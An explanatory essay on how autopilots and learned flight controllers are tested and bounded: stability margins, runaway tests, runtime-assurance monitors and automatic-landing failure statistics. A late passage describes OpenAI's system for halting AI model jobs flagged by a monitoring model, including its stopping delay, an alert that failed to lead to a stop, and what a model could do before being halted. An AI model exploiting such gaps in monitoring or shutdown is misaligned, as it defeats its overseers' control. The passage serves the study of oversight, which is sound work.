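inertia × roll acceleration = aileron effect × aileron angle − damping × roll rate

The real gyroscope sensed the cradle's movement, the real motor responded, and the model used the motor's position to calculate the next movement. Engineers had to write equations only for the aircraft, because the test included the autopilot's actual slack, friction and air pressure.

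In the simulator, with the same aircraft figures, the autopilot damped a disturbance quickly, which contradicted the plots. Something like the predicted oscillation appeared only when Seaberg raised the aileron effect from 407 to 1,063 foot-pounds per radian. The cradle then kept swinging erratically by 1.5 degrees to either side and stopped after 8.5 seconds, though a slight knock would have kept it going. He suspected that the sine-wave approximation had caused the false prediction.

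This error was on the safe side, but the method did not guarantee that it would be. Seaberg put the simulator's overall accuracy at within 20%, and it could reproduce only the conditions that someone had thought to set. A NACA team investigated a small pitch oscillation in the flight of a scale model of a Grumman fighter, which was dropped from the air under autopilot control. *Laboratory Investigation of Two Autopilots for a 4/10-Scale Drop Model* reports that the autopilot and model were stable together, but that the autopilot's own characteristics changed in a dive and made an oscillation possible. A bench test at one steady condition would not have shown this change.

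### Toward the edges of the flight envelope

Speed changes the loop even if the autopilot stays the same. At a given height, the force from a control surface grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. A gain margin of 2 at 300 knots would therefore be gone at about

300 × √2 = 424 knots

if nothing else changed. Extra damping at the higher speed can help, and designers could lower the gain as the speed rose. (The autopilot of the X-15 rocket plane adjusted its own.) Either way, a margin measured at one speed says little about a much higher one.

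Flight testers therefore expanded the flight envelope step by step. They began at a moderate speed and a safe height, after establishing that the aircraft could survive an autopilot runaway. At each speed, the pilot gave the controls a short kick, and engineers measured how fast the oscillation died out before clearing the next step. For example, each swing might be 30% as large as the one before at 300 knots, 45% at 350 and 60% at 400. If that trend continued in a straight line, the swings would stop shrinking at about 530 knots, so the team would stop testing well below that speed or change the autopilot.

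The method works because each flight checks the model used to approve the next one. It also relies on stability declining gradually. Seaberg's autopilot was more stable than a comparable linear one over part of its range, but it went from stable to unstable more abruptly as the aileron effect increased. With a system like that, the last safe flight can give little warning that the next will be unstable.

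### Sweeping a neural network

A learned controller with frozen weights can go through the same frequency sweep. Computing time counts as delay. If a larger network takes 0.1 seconds longer to answer, then at one cycle every two seconds it uses up

360 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 18 degrees

of phase margin, however accurate its answers are.

The sweep test assumes linearity, but many networks are linear only in pieces, so their gain can change from one piece to the next. Suppose a network replaces the delayed autopilot above and learns a gain of 0.5 for errors up to 5 degrees and 1.5 for each degree beyond that. A sweep with 2-degree waves gives the same 6 dB gain margin and 47-degree phase margin as before. A heading error that starts at 20 degrees, however, runs 20, 20, −5, −30, −27.5, 12.5, 48.75. In a real aircraft, the limited movement of the controls would stop the commands from growing like this,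 but the aircraft could still swing wildly or go out of control.

So a tester has to repeat the sweep with waves of different sizes, and around many combinations of speed, height and attitude. NACA's engineers had the same problem with autopilots that could command only full left or full right. *A method for studying the hunting oscillations of an airplane* replaced the sine wave with a square wave to predict the size and frequency of the resulting swing. This worked because the engineers knew the shape of the command in advance. Nobody knows in advance where a trained network's gain will change, though a tester can map the changes if the network has only a few inputs.

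Simulator testing and the gradual expansion of flight conditions can be used for learned systems with little change, and simulators can now run millions of flights. The steps between flight conditions may need to be smaller, because there is less reason to expect a network's behavior to change gradually from one to the next.

### Proving that a loop settles

For some small loops, mathematicians can now prove stability for every starting point in a region, rather than only testing a sweep of them. The usual method needs a Lyapunov function, a formula V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If V falls at every step, and no step leaves the region where this holds, the system has to settle at the target.

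*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can check this when the controller, and often V itself, is a neural network. The program calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the change in V over a box of states. If the limit is below zero, every state in the box passes. If not, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

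A loop that halves its error x at each step can be checked with V = x². For errors between 1 and 2, the new V is at most 1 and the old V is at least 1, so the change is at most zero. This check is inconclusive because it does not prove that V falls. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives upper bounds on the change of 0.56 − 1 = −0.44 for the lower half and 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 for the upper half, so both halves pass. The calculation covers every error between 1 and 2, including those that ordinary tests would skip.

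It becomes expensive as the number of states grows, a state being one of the quantities that describe the motion, such as an angle or its rate of change. Cutting each state's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two states and a trillion for six. A good program splits only where it must, but the growth is still steep, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found:

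| System | States | What they established | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and similar systems | 2 | Proof of stability | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Proof of stability | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof only that it stays within a certain set of states | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated flights all settled | No proof |

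For the 12-state drone, longer searches often still found states where V did not decrease. These states rule out this proof, but they do not show that the drone would crash, because V might be a poor choice.

The networks are small too. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) used controllers with 177 weights on two systems with two states each, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. After proving stability in the region used for training, they widened it ring by ring until a ring failed the stability check, a mathematical version of expanding the flight envelope. With their best design, the proven region for the pendulum grew about sixfold on average. For the vehicle, a simple quadratic Lyapunov function gave a final region with more than twice the area of any neural one.

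They also had to leave out a small zone around the target, where V changes too little to check. Such a proof can guarantee that the system returns close to its target, but it can't rule out a small limit cycle like the New Mexico's inside the zone.

Some controllers perform better than their proofs guarantee. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a neural controller holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, and the Lyapunov function V falls over a larger region than the proof covers. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) note that exact checks are hard to scale to many states and deep networks. They prove a different property, that any two flights under the same controller draw closer together.

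All of this still assumes that engineers know how the aircraft behaves. The stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), for example, replaces the equations of a drone with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to the imitation and not necessarily to the drone. Engineers can allow for some error by requiring the proof to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. They could also require it to hold for every control strength from half to double the expected one, which would serve the same purpose as a gain margin, but each uncertain quantity adds another dimension to the boxes.

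Designers of larger systems can avoid proving anything about the network on its own. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds a neural network to a conventional drone controller so that the combination keeps the conventional controller's stability guarantee. The network helps the drone follow a fast path more closely, and engineers can still use pencil and paper to analyse the part responsible for stability.

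## Limiting the damage a failed autopilot could do

Stability margins apply to a working autopilot, so they don't help if a wire breaks and the motor drives the elevator as far as it will go. Engineers called this failure a runaway, or hardover, and tested for it by causing one in flight. If the aircraft survived the worst the autopilot could do, the autopilot's inner workings mattered much less.

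The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, applied this principle to airliners. The FAA's *14CFR 25.1329* (2022) reproduces an older version of its rule, which bans autopilots that can cause hazardous loads or hazardous changes of flight path. The ban also covers malfunctions, "assuming that corrective action begins within a reasonable period of time," so the test needed a definition of a reasonable period.

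### Causing a runaway on purpose

The test is older than the FAA. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1956) describes it in guidance on the Civil Air Regulations, the American rules of the time. In cruise it went roughly as follows:

1. Engineers work out what each single failure in the autopilot could do and pick the worst. If one broken part could move both the elevator and the ailerons, the test has to move both.
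2. With the autopilot flying the aircraft normally, they feed in a signal that has the same effect as the failure.
3. An accelerometer shows when the aircraft begins to respond. The pilot waits three more seconds.
4. The pilot disconnects the autopilot or overpowers it by hand, and returns to normal flight.
5. The engineers check the speeds and loads and record the greatest loss of height.

The load had to stay between 0 g, at which loose objects float, and 2 g, at which everything weighs twice as much as in level flight. The Civil Aeronautics Administration accepted more than 2 g if analysis had already shown that the structure could take it. The emergency procedures in the flight manual gave the loss of height, so that pilots knew how far the aircraft might drop if the autopilot ran away.

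Suppose a runaway takes the load to 0 g at once. The aircraft falls freely, and after three seconds it has lost 144 feet and is sinking at 96 feet per second. If the pilot then pulls up at 2 g, stopping the descent takes another three seconds and another 144 feet:

height lost = acceleration × delay² = 32 × 3² = 288 feet

With a delay of one second, the loss would be only 32 feet.

### Three seconds in cruise, one on approach

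The delay was one second for an approach on the instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark a sloping path down to the runway. This shorter delay made the test easier to pass where the aircraft had the least height to spare, which is defensible only if pilots watch the autopilot more closely near the ground.

The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965) moved the start of the delay to the moment the pilot recognised the fault, because pilots have no accelerometer to tell them that the aircraft has started to respond. They notice instead that it is leaving its path, that the controls are moving oddly, or that a warning has come on. If recognition takes one second, the pilot acts after four seconds instead of three, and the loss in the example rises from 288 feet to 512.

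| Part of the flight | Delay in 1956, from the aircraft's response | Delay in 1965, from the pilot's recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise and descent | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Turns | Not specified | 1 second |
| Instrument approach | 1 second | 1 second |
| Lowest part of the approach, with the pilot looking outside | Not specified | None |

The FAA kept these delays in its July 1968 revision of the guidance, *Automatic Pilot System Approval*. Both versions let the pilot know the purpose of an approach test but not when the fault would come. Withholding the timing made the test more realistic, though a test pilot who expects a failure is still more alert than a tired airline pilot.

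The FAA also used the results to decide how low pilots could use the autopilot. Engineers plotted the worst dip below the approach path against a line that began 15 feet above the start of the runway and rose one foot for every 29 feet of distance. The autopilot's minimum height was the height at which the dip just touched this line. If the path slopes at 3 degrees and crosses the start of the runway at 50 feet, the line is at about 114 feet when the aircraft is at 200 feet, which leaves 86 feet for a runaway and recovery. At 100 feet, only 52 feet are left. The real calculation also allowed for the aircraft's forward movement during the dip. A manufacturer whose autopilot lost more height could still get it approved with a higher minimum.

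### Making the worst case smaller

Designers could make a runaway milder by limiting the autopilot's authority, the largest movement or force it could command. One way was to connect the motor to the control cables through a clutch that slipped above a set force.

Limiting the motor's force has an advantage over limiting the elevator's movement, because it keeps the worst runaway about equally strong as airspeed changes. The air's push on the elevator grows with the elevator's angle and with the square of the airspeed, so a motor that can hold the elevator at 10 degrees at 150 knots can hold it at only about 2.5 degrees at 300. The elevator's effect on the aircraft grows in the same proportion, so those two angles have about the same effect at their respective speeds. A fixed stop at 10 degrees would allow a runaway four times as strong at 300 knots as at 150.

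An autopilot with too little force is useless, so the Civil Aeronautics Administration had engineers find both the lowest force at which the autopilot still controlled the aircraft adequately and the highest at which a runaway was still safe. Every unit in service had to stay between these limits. For example, if an autopilot needs 20 pounds of force in rough air and a runaway becomes dangerous above 35, a clutch set at 27 pounds leaves some room for wear. If the autopilot needs 40 pounds in rough air, no setting satisfies both limits, and the manufacturer has to forbid using the autopilot in rough air or find another way to stop a runaway.

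Pilots had two ways to stop a failed autopilot. They could press a disconnect button, which had to be on both control wheels, on the side away from the throttles, so that a pilot could reach it while keeping one hand on the throttles. They could also overpower the autopilot's motor by pushing against it with the controls. On an aircraft without the button, this was allowed to take no more than 50 pounds of force for pitch, 30 for roll or 150 on the rudder pedals.

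A broken button or a seized clutch goes unnoticed until someone needs it. In its criteria for electrical systems, the Civil Aeronautics Administration therefore told engineers to consider any failure that would go unnoticed in normal operation and routine checks together with a second failure. Crews could also check for such faults before flight. In the procedure in a US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-223-10*, they engage the autopilot on the ground and slowly push the pedals and control wheel against it.

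A comparison monitor could react faster than a pilot. It compared two measurements that should agree, such as the commanded and actual positions of the elevator, and disconnected the autopilot if they differed too much. Later designs compared whole redundant channels. In the 0 g example, suppose a monitor cuts off the motor half a second after the failure and the elevator returns to neutral. Even if the pilot doesn't pull up until three seconds after the failure, the aircraft loses about 48 feet instead of 288.

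The monitor's threshold must be low enough to catch a runaway early, but high enough that the monitor doesn't disconnect a healthy autopilot in a gust. The aviation safety recommendation *SE032* calls for designers to make sure that monitors don't disconnect an autopilot that is properly correcting a deviation.

### Where the runaway test fell short

Engineers must know the worst case to run the test, and it is not always the largest steady command. An aircraft's structure tends to vibrate at certain frequencies, so a control surface moving back and forth at one of them can build up larger loads than a single push. In 1965 the FAA added a test for this, which used an oscillating signal strong enough to drive the control motor's amplifier to its limit. Engineers ran it over a range of frequencies and checked that the peak loads stayed within the structure's design limits.

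A weak fault can also do more harm than a strong one if nobody notices it. An aircraft that accelerates downward at a twentieth of gravity for 20 seconds loses about 320 feet, more than in the earlier free-fall example. Timing from when the fault is recognized helps to account for such faults, but only if engineers think to test them. The FAA's circulars left out mechanical failures of the gyroscope that showed the aircraft's attitude, so an autopilot could pass without being tested for every failure.

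The pilot also has to respond correctly. In the two simulator studies in *Automation in General Aviation*, pilots faced several kinds of autopilot malfunction. Wrong responses often risked losing a lot of height, overstressing the airframe or losing the aircraft.

In April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with its autopilot in the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The pilots pushed the nose down against the autopilot, which responded by trimming the aircraft further nose-up. The Airbus A300-600 eventually stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Investigators ruled that the fatal mistake was trying to correct the autopilot's commands by hand, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006).

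In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Administration had accepted overpowering the autopilot as one of two ways to recover. It had also required that no failure of the automatic trim create a hazard. At Nagoya, the trim followed a command that the pilots did not want, and over many seconds it built up more nose-up force than they could counter with the elevator. A runaway test would not have covered this, because it starts with a broken part and the trim had not failed.

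Finally, the pilot has to be able to recover the aircraft. A few feet above the runway in fog, the pilot may not have enough height or visibility to take over, so disconnecting the autopilot is no longer safe.

### A trusted monitor around a learned controller

The runaway test transfers to a learned controller better than most of the old practices, because a full elevator command has the same effect whether it comes from a broken wire or a neural network. Engineers can force the worst command at the network's output and fly the same test. In runtime assurance, a computer takes over the pilot's job of detecting the fault and recovering. A simple monitor tracks the aircraft and switches control to a simple backup before the complex controller can do serious harm.

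The current aviation standard for limiting this damage is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It divides the protection into an input manager that handles the data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must meet the level of assurance the safety assessment requires. The complex controller does not have to, so developers can use it even when the usual certification evidence for it is unavailable.

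The backup can be less capable than the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this arrangement separates capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can affect the aircraft only while the monitor allows it.

The monitor has to switch while the backup still has room to recover. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second toward a boundary that it must not cross. It can speed up or brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the switch takes half a second. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates toward the boundary during that half second:

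distance during the switch = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 10.5 metres

speed after the switch = 20 + 4 × 0.5 = 22 metres per second

braking distance = 22² ÷ (2 × 4) = 60.5 metres

The monitor must therefore take over at least 71 metres from the boundary. Like a runaway test, the calculation combines a worst-case command, a delay and a recovery. In both cases, the resulting limit also makes the aircraft less useful. Here, the drone can't fly at that speed in the last 71 metres, even if the learned controller would have stopped in time.

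ASTM's first worked example is a system that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. The US Air Force and NASA tested one on the F-16 fighter by having test pilots fly toward the ground and mountainsides until it took over. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares that path with a stored terrain map and takes control at almost the last moment, so that it rarely interferes with normal flying. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona.

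Here the complex controller is a person, which ASTM explicitly allows. The F-16 tests are good evidence that a monitor can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can inspect. They don't show how often a neural network would trigger the backup, and a network that did so on every tenth flight might be safe but useless.

This approach also makes retraining easier. Because the evidence for safety rests mainly on the monitor and the backup rather than on tests of the network, developers can replace the network after certification with much less new approval work. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) accepts that the learned part may still contain surprises and aims to keep them from affecting safety.

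A monitor can limit the damage only from dangers it can detect. If the runway finder mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the aircraft may fly a smooth approach to the wrong place without exceeding any limit on speed or load. To catch the error, the monitor needs another source of position, which can be much less accurate than the runway finder. Satellite navigation accurate to 10 metres can reveal a taxiway 100 metres to the side, but it would miss a 5-metre error at the edge of the runway.

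### When the output is text, code or advice

An elevator motor has a maximum force, but text has no such limit. The harm it can do depends on who or what acts on it. If an AI agent can spend money, change files or run programs, its permissions can limit the damage as limited authority does for an autopilot, and a tester can again assume the worst possible failure. An agent that may spend at most 50 dollars a day can waste no more than that, however badly it fails.

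The damage code can do is harder to limit. In a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, code can affect only what is inside, but once someone installs it on a hospital's servers, it can do whatever those servers allow. Advice takes effect when someone follows it. If a model suggests ten times the right dose of a drug, a separate pharmacy check can stop the order because the dose exceeds a known maximum. The same check would miss a normal dose of the wrong drug.

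A developer can also stop the model. OpenAI has built a central system that tracks and halts model jobs on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the mechanism. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can flag a job to be stopped. The next time that job requests model output, the computer that would produce it checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay occurs because these computers store permissions briefly, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If the halting system fails, the computers reject every request. That default is sensible for research jobs, which can wait, but not for a controller keeping an aircraft in the air.

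The 35 seconds start at the decision, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide. If monitoring takes a minute and people take five more to decide, the job runs for about six and a half minutes, and removing the 35 seconds would shorten that by only about 9%. An alert may also fail to lead to action. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop. The FAA addressed the same problem by injecting faults without warning the pilot and timing the whole response, and an AI company can run that kind of drill too.

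Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model can reach. A model with an internet connection could send a file out in less than a second, while one in a sealed sandbox can do little outside it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly includes sandboxes for models during research, along with monitoring. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot can take over flying the aircraft, but if a model is stopped while reorganising a database, the database stays half reorganised until someone repairs it.

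## Automatic landing and the proof of very rare failures

An airliner approaching at 130 knots on a 3-degree path sinks about 11 feet per second, so it descends the last 50 feet in four or five seconds. The runaway tests relied on the pilot to recover, but in thick fog a pilot can't do that in so little time, so engineers had to show instead that the system itself would almost never fail.

### What 10,000 safe landings could prove

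Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a branch of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, first demonstrated a complete automatic landing system in July 1950. *The Development of Automatic Landing* (Reasson, 2011), a recollection by someone who worked at the unit from 1955 to 1958, describes how the unit moved the system from a small transport to larger aircraft and jets.

The radio beams of the instrument landing system guided the aircraft down to about 200 feet. Below that, reflections from buildings made the beams inaccurate (Ferrier, 2024, *Blind Faith*), so the autopilot stopped following their slope and held the aircraft's attitude and speed. At about 70 feet it began to reduce power and raise the nose, a manoeuvre called the flare, and just before touchdown it lined the aircraft up with the runway. A radio altimeter measured height with a resolution of 2 feet. A magnetic cable on the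 ground provided sideways guidance until better radio transmitters made it obsolete in the early 1960s.

The unit's superintendent was already confident about accuracy. *Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959) reports that in tests in all weathers, the system landed much better than pilots did by hand in good visibility. The remaining problem for civil aviation was safety and reliability. The system had only one channel, so a single broken part could disable it. Accurate landings with working equipment did not show how often that would happen. The Royal Air Force accepted the single-channel system for its Vulcan bomber in 1961.

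That year the Air Registration Board, which set airworthiness standards for British civil aircraft, issued a working document on automatic landing. Its target is usually given as one fatal accident in ten million landings. REasson recalls that the airlines, the industry and the authorities agreed on maximum tolerable failure rates, but doesn't give the rates.

In December 1962 the Minister of Aviation, Julian Amery, told Parliament that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard (1962) records the answer). To see what that could prove, let p be the chance that a landing fails. If the landings are independent, the chance of n landings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

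(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 landings, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the target of one in ten million. To bring the bound down to the target, the unit would have needed 30 million landings without a fatal accident.

Even 3 in 10,000 is optimistic. Amery counted safe landings, but the formula applies to all attempts, including bad ones. Ferrier mentions a research aircraft, an Avro Anson, that landed so hard that its undercarriage collapsed. If one failure belongs in the count, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The total also combined landings by several types of aircraft, made while engineers were still changing the system. One Canberra jet tended to land nose wheel first early in 1958 and had improved by June, so its earlier landings were evidence about a different set of adjustments.

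Automatic landings accumulated slowly in airline service. By 1980 the Trident, the airliner that used automatic landing most, had made more than 50,000 of them. If none ended in a fatal accident, the bound on the fatal accident rate was still one in 17,000 landings. At the pace the Trident fleet was making them, 30 million landings would have taken about 9,000 years.

### Extrapolating from ordinary landings

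Besides recording whether a landing was safe, engineers can measure how far along the runway the aircraft touched down, how far it was from the centreline and how fast it was sinking. If these measurements follow a known probability distribution, engineers can use a few hundred landings to estimate the chance of a result far worse than any they observed.

Today EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts a touchdown sink rate of up to 10 feet per second as one way to show that the landing will not overload the structure, or a higher rate if the structure was approved for it (*CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*). Suppose the sink rate in a set of trials averages 2 feet per second, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 10-foot-per-second limit is then (10 − 2) ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3, standard deviations above the average. If sink rates follow a bell curve, only about one landing in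 20 million would exceed it.

Small mistakes have a very large effect that far out:

| Assumption about the spread | Landings that exceed 10 feet per second |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.5 | 1 in 20 million |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.65 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Standard deviation 1.5, but 4.5 in one landing out of 1,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

In the second row, the true spread is 10% larger than the estimate. This could easily happen, because an estimate from 100 landings is typically off by about 7%. More landings would reduce that error but might not reveal the problem in the third row, where a rare condition, such as a violent gust near the ground, triples the spread once in 1,000 landings. The overall standard deviation rises only from 1.5 to 1.506, and in a trial of 1,000 landings the single gusty one would probably look ordinary. Yet excessive sink rates are more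 than 700 times as common as the bell curve predicts.

Engineers therefore need to know what causes touchdown points to scatter. They can simulate the aircraft, autopilot, radio beam and wind, check that the simulated touchdowns scatter like the measured ones, and then simulate rare conditions as often as they like. But the check against real flights mostly covers ordinary weather, so the simulated and measured landings can agree well even if the model of strong gusts is wrong.

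One safeguard is to test a rare condition as if it were certain. The European rules include cases in which one variable stays at its most adverse value while the others vary as expected. For landings guided by satellite, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* includes undetected satellite faults among the errors the aircraft must tolerate. When calculating how well the aircraft will land, the manufacturer can't dismiss such a fault as too rare to matter.

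A limit on each landing also does not account for damage that accumulates over many landings. Ferrier reports that inaccurate flares occasionally caused hard landings in early Tridents, that inspectors in the 1970s found fatigue cracks in some of their wing spars, and that the airline scrapped the cracked aircraft because repairs would have cost too much.

### Two channels, three channels

Touchdown statistics describe landings in which the equipment works. To estimate how often the equipment would break, engineers used the failure rates of its parts, which are much easier to measure than the failure rate of a landing. A laboratory can run 1,000 identical relays at once for six weeks and accumulate about a million hours of operation.

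As an invented example, take a channel with 1,000 essential parts, each of which fails on average once in a million hours. The channel then fails about once in 1,000 hours. If a failure is dangerous only in the last 36 seconds of a landing, or 0.01 hours, the chance of a dangerous one is

p = 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

This is still 100 times the target. Improving every part a hundredfold would close the gap, but it was more practical to add channels.

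If a system has only two channels and they disagree, it can't identify the faulty one, so the safe response is to disconnect both. That helps only if the pilot can finish the landing. With three channels, the system can disconnect the one that differs from the other two and continue the landing. British European Airways chose this triplex arrangement for the Trident. The British Overseas Airways Corporation chose a duplicated system for the VC10, with monitoring to identify the failed channel.

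A triplex system fails if two or more channels fail during the same 36 seconds. If they fail independently, the chance is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in 10 billion

or about 330 times better than the target. No trial could have demonstrated such a figure directly. It comes from multiplying together failure rates that engineers could measure.

The calculation assumes that all three channels are working when the landing begins. If one has already failed unnoticed, a failure in either of the others leaves two channels that disagree. The chance of that is 2p, or 2 in 100,000, which is twice the chance that a single channel fails. The crew therefore needs a reliable indication that all three are working before committing to the landing.

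Healthy channels never agree exactly, and early in the Trident programme, small differences between them caused what engineers called nuisance disconnects. According to REasson, the industry eventually solved this with torque switches that had a controlled amount of free play, so a channel dropped out only when it differed by more than a set amount.

### When channels fail together

The more serious assumption is independence. If a share s of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables all three at once, then

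chance of system failure ≈ 3p² + s × p

With s at 5%, the second term is 5 in 10 million, or five times the target. A fourth channel would reduce only the first term, which now hardly matters, so it would add weight and cost for almost no benefit. To meet the target, no more than 1% of channel failures could have a shared cause, and even that would leave no allowance for bad touchdowns or any other danger.

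This is common-cause failure. The Trident's designers tried to prevent it by giving the three channels no common elements, so that a broken power supply, for example, could not stop all of them. But the channels still relied on the same radio beam from the ground. And if they started the flare too late in some particular wind, all three would do so together, and voting would not detect the error.

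Trials could not measure the rate of failures from shared causes either. A rate of 5 in 10 million means an average of one such failure every two million landings. Engineers had to look for shared causes on the drawings, remove them, and then judge how many they had missed.

The airlines also had a way to start before the proof was complete. While the pilot can see the runway and take over, the fatal risk is

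chance of system failure × chance that the pilot fails to recover

If the system fails once in 100,000 landings and pilots rescue 99 out of 100 of those, the accident rate is already one in ten million. Certification therefore proceeded in steps, each allowing the crew to descend lower before they had to see the runway. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a trade journal's notice, reports that the Air Registration Board approved automatic flares by the Trident's duplex system on 3 June 1965. The first on a scheduled flight took place a week later, with eighty passengers aboard. Landings in clear weather supplied data on touchdowns and equipment failures for the next step. But with each step the pilot contributed less to safety, and the argument depended more on the equipment's calculated failure rate.

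### Why the calculation stops at design errors

Digital flight controls made engineers reexamine these calculations. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that hardware certification had traditionally counted physical failures and left out design errors. This was sometimes reasonable, because a simple design that changed little from one model to the next was almost certainly correct. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are design errors, and three computers running the same program will make the same mistake.

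One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of the program and use the majority output. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study by Butler and Finelli, shows how much this depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100 if they are not.

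Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than that assumption implies. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

Such an experiment can show that versions do not fail independently, but it cannot show that they are independent enough for a very reliable system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

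Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record is worth to someone with no earlier opinion about the system. By their formula, applied here to landings,

chance that the next m landings are all safe = n ÷ (n + m)

After 10,000 safe landings, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be safe is only one half. For the next 30 million, it is about one in 3,000. Much greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the success of earlier products built by the same method. But if ten out of ten earlier products succeeded, similar reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, far below what an airliner needs. A repair can't simply be counted as further evidence of safety either, because it may introduce a new fault that only more failure-free running could rule out.

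Testing can still be feasible when a system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to one failure in a billion ten-hour missions takes about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if testers can run and check each input in a tenth of a second. For a flight control system with ten inputs a second, it takes over a million years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one case, though probably not in every case. He warns that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce the risk.

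More generally, Littlewood and Strigini advise against needing such extreme reliability from complex software. The British nuclear industry's guidelines, for example, did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any greater reliability had to come from separate protection. An aircraft a few feet above a foggy runway has fewer alternatives if its landing software fails.

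### Downer on stable designs

In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) tries to explain how airliners achieve such low failure rates if nobody can prove them in advance. He agrees that tests and redundancy calculations can't justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours, because they never represent the real world perfectly. He argues that regulators actually rely on the service records of earlier airliners. A new airliner differs so little from its predecessors that their records predict how it will perform, much as past breakdowns predict how often a rifle will jam.

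This requires a great deal of flying and design stability, meaning that manufacturers change little at a time. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. Investigators study each accident closely, and because designs stay similar, a lesson from one model usually applies to the next. Downer develops the argument at book length in *Rational Accidents*.

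Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, which differed radically from earlier airliners. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. With only one crash, the 95% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. Downer also cites an estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in ten million per flight. Even the lowest rate in Concorde's range is several times higher.

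Downer's argument only partly fits automatic landing. The design was stable, in that REasson understood the system in use in 2011 to be basically the experimental one of 1950, and bombers used it before airliners did. But the Trident's triplex system had no predecessor with a long record, and its own 50,000 landings by 1980 were hundreds of times too few to show that it met its target. The failure rates and the redundancy calculation must therefore have been important in the decision to approve it. Downer's argument better explains why airliners as a whole became so safe than how the board could have known in the 1960s that this system would meet its target.

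### Identical copies and short-lived versions

The 3/n rule applies to a learned system just as it did to the Trident and to the road mileage of driverless cars. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, outline a certification process that treats the trained network as a black box and evaluates it to produce a failure probability. The process includes synthetic as well as real data, which makes very large tests practical. If a simulated landing takes one second to compute, 1,000 computers can run 30 million in less than nine hours.

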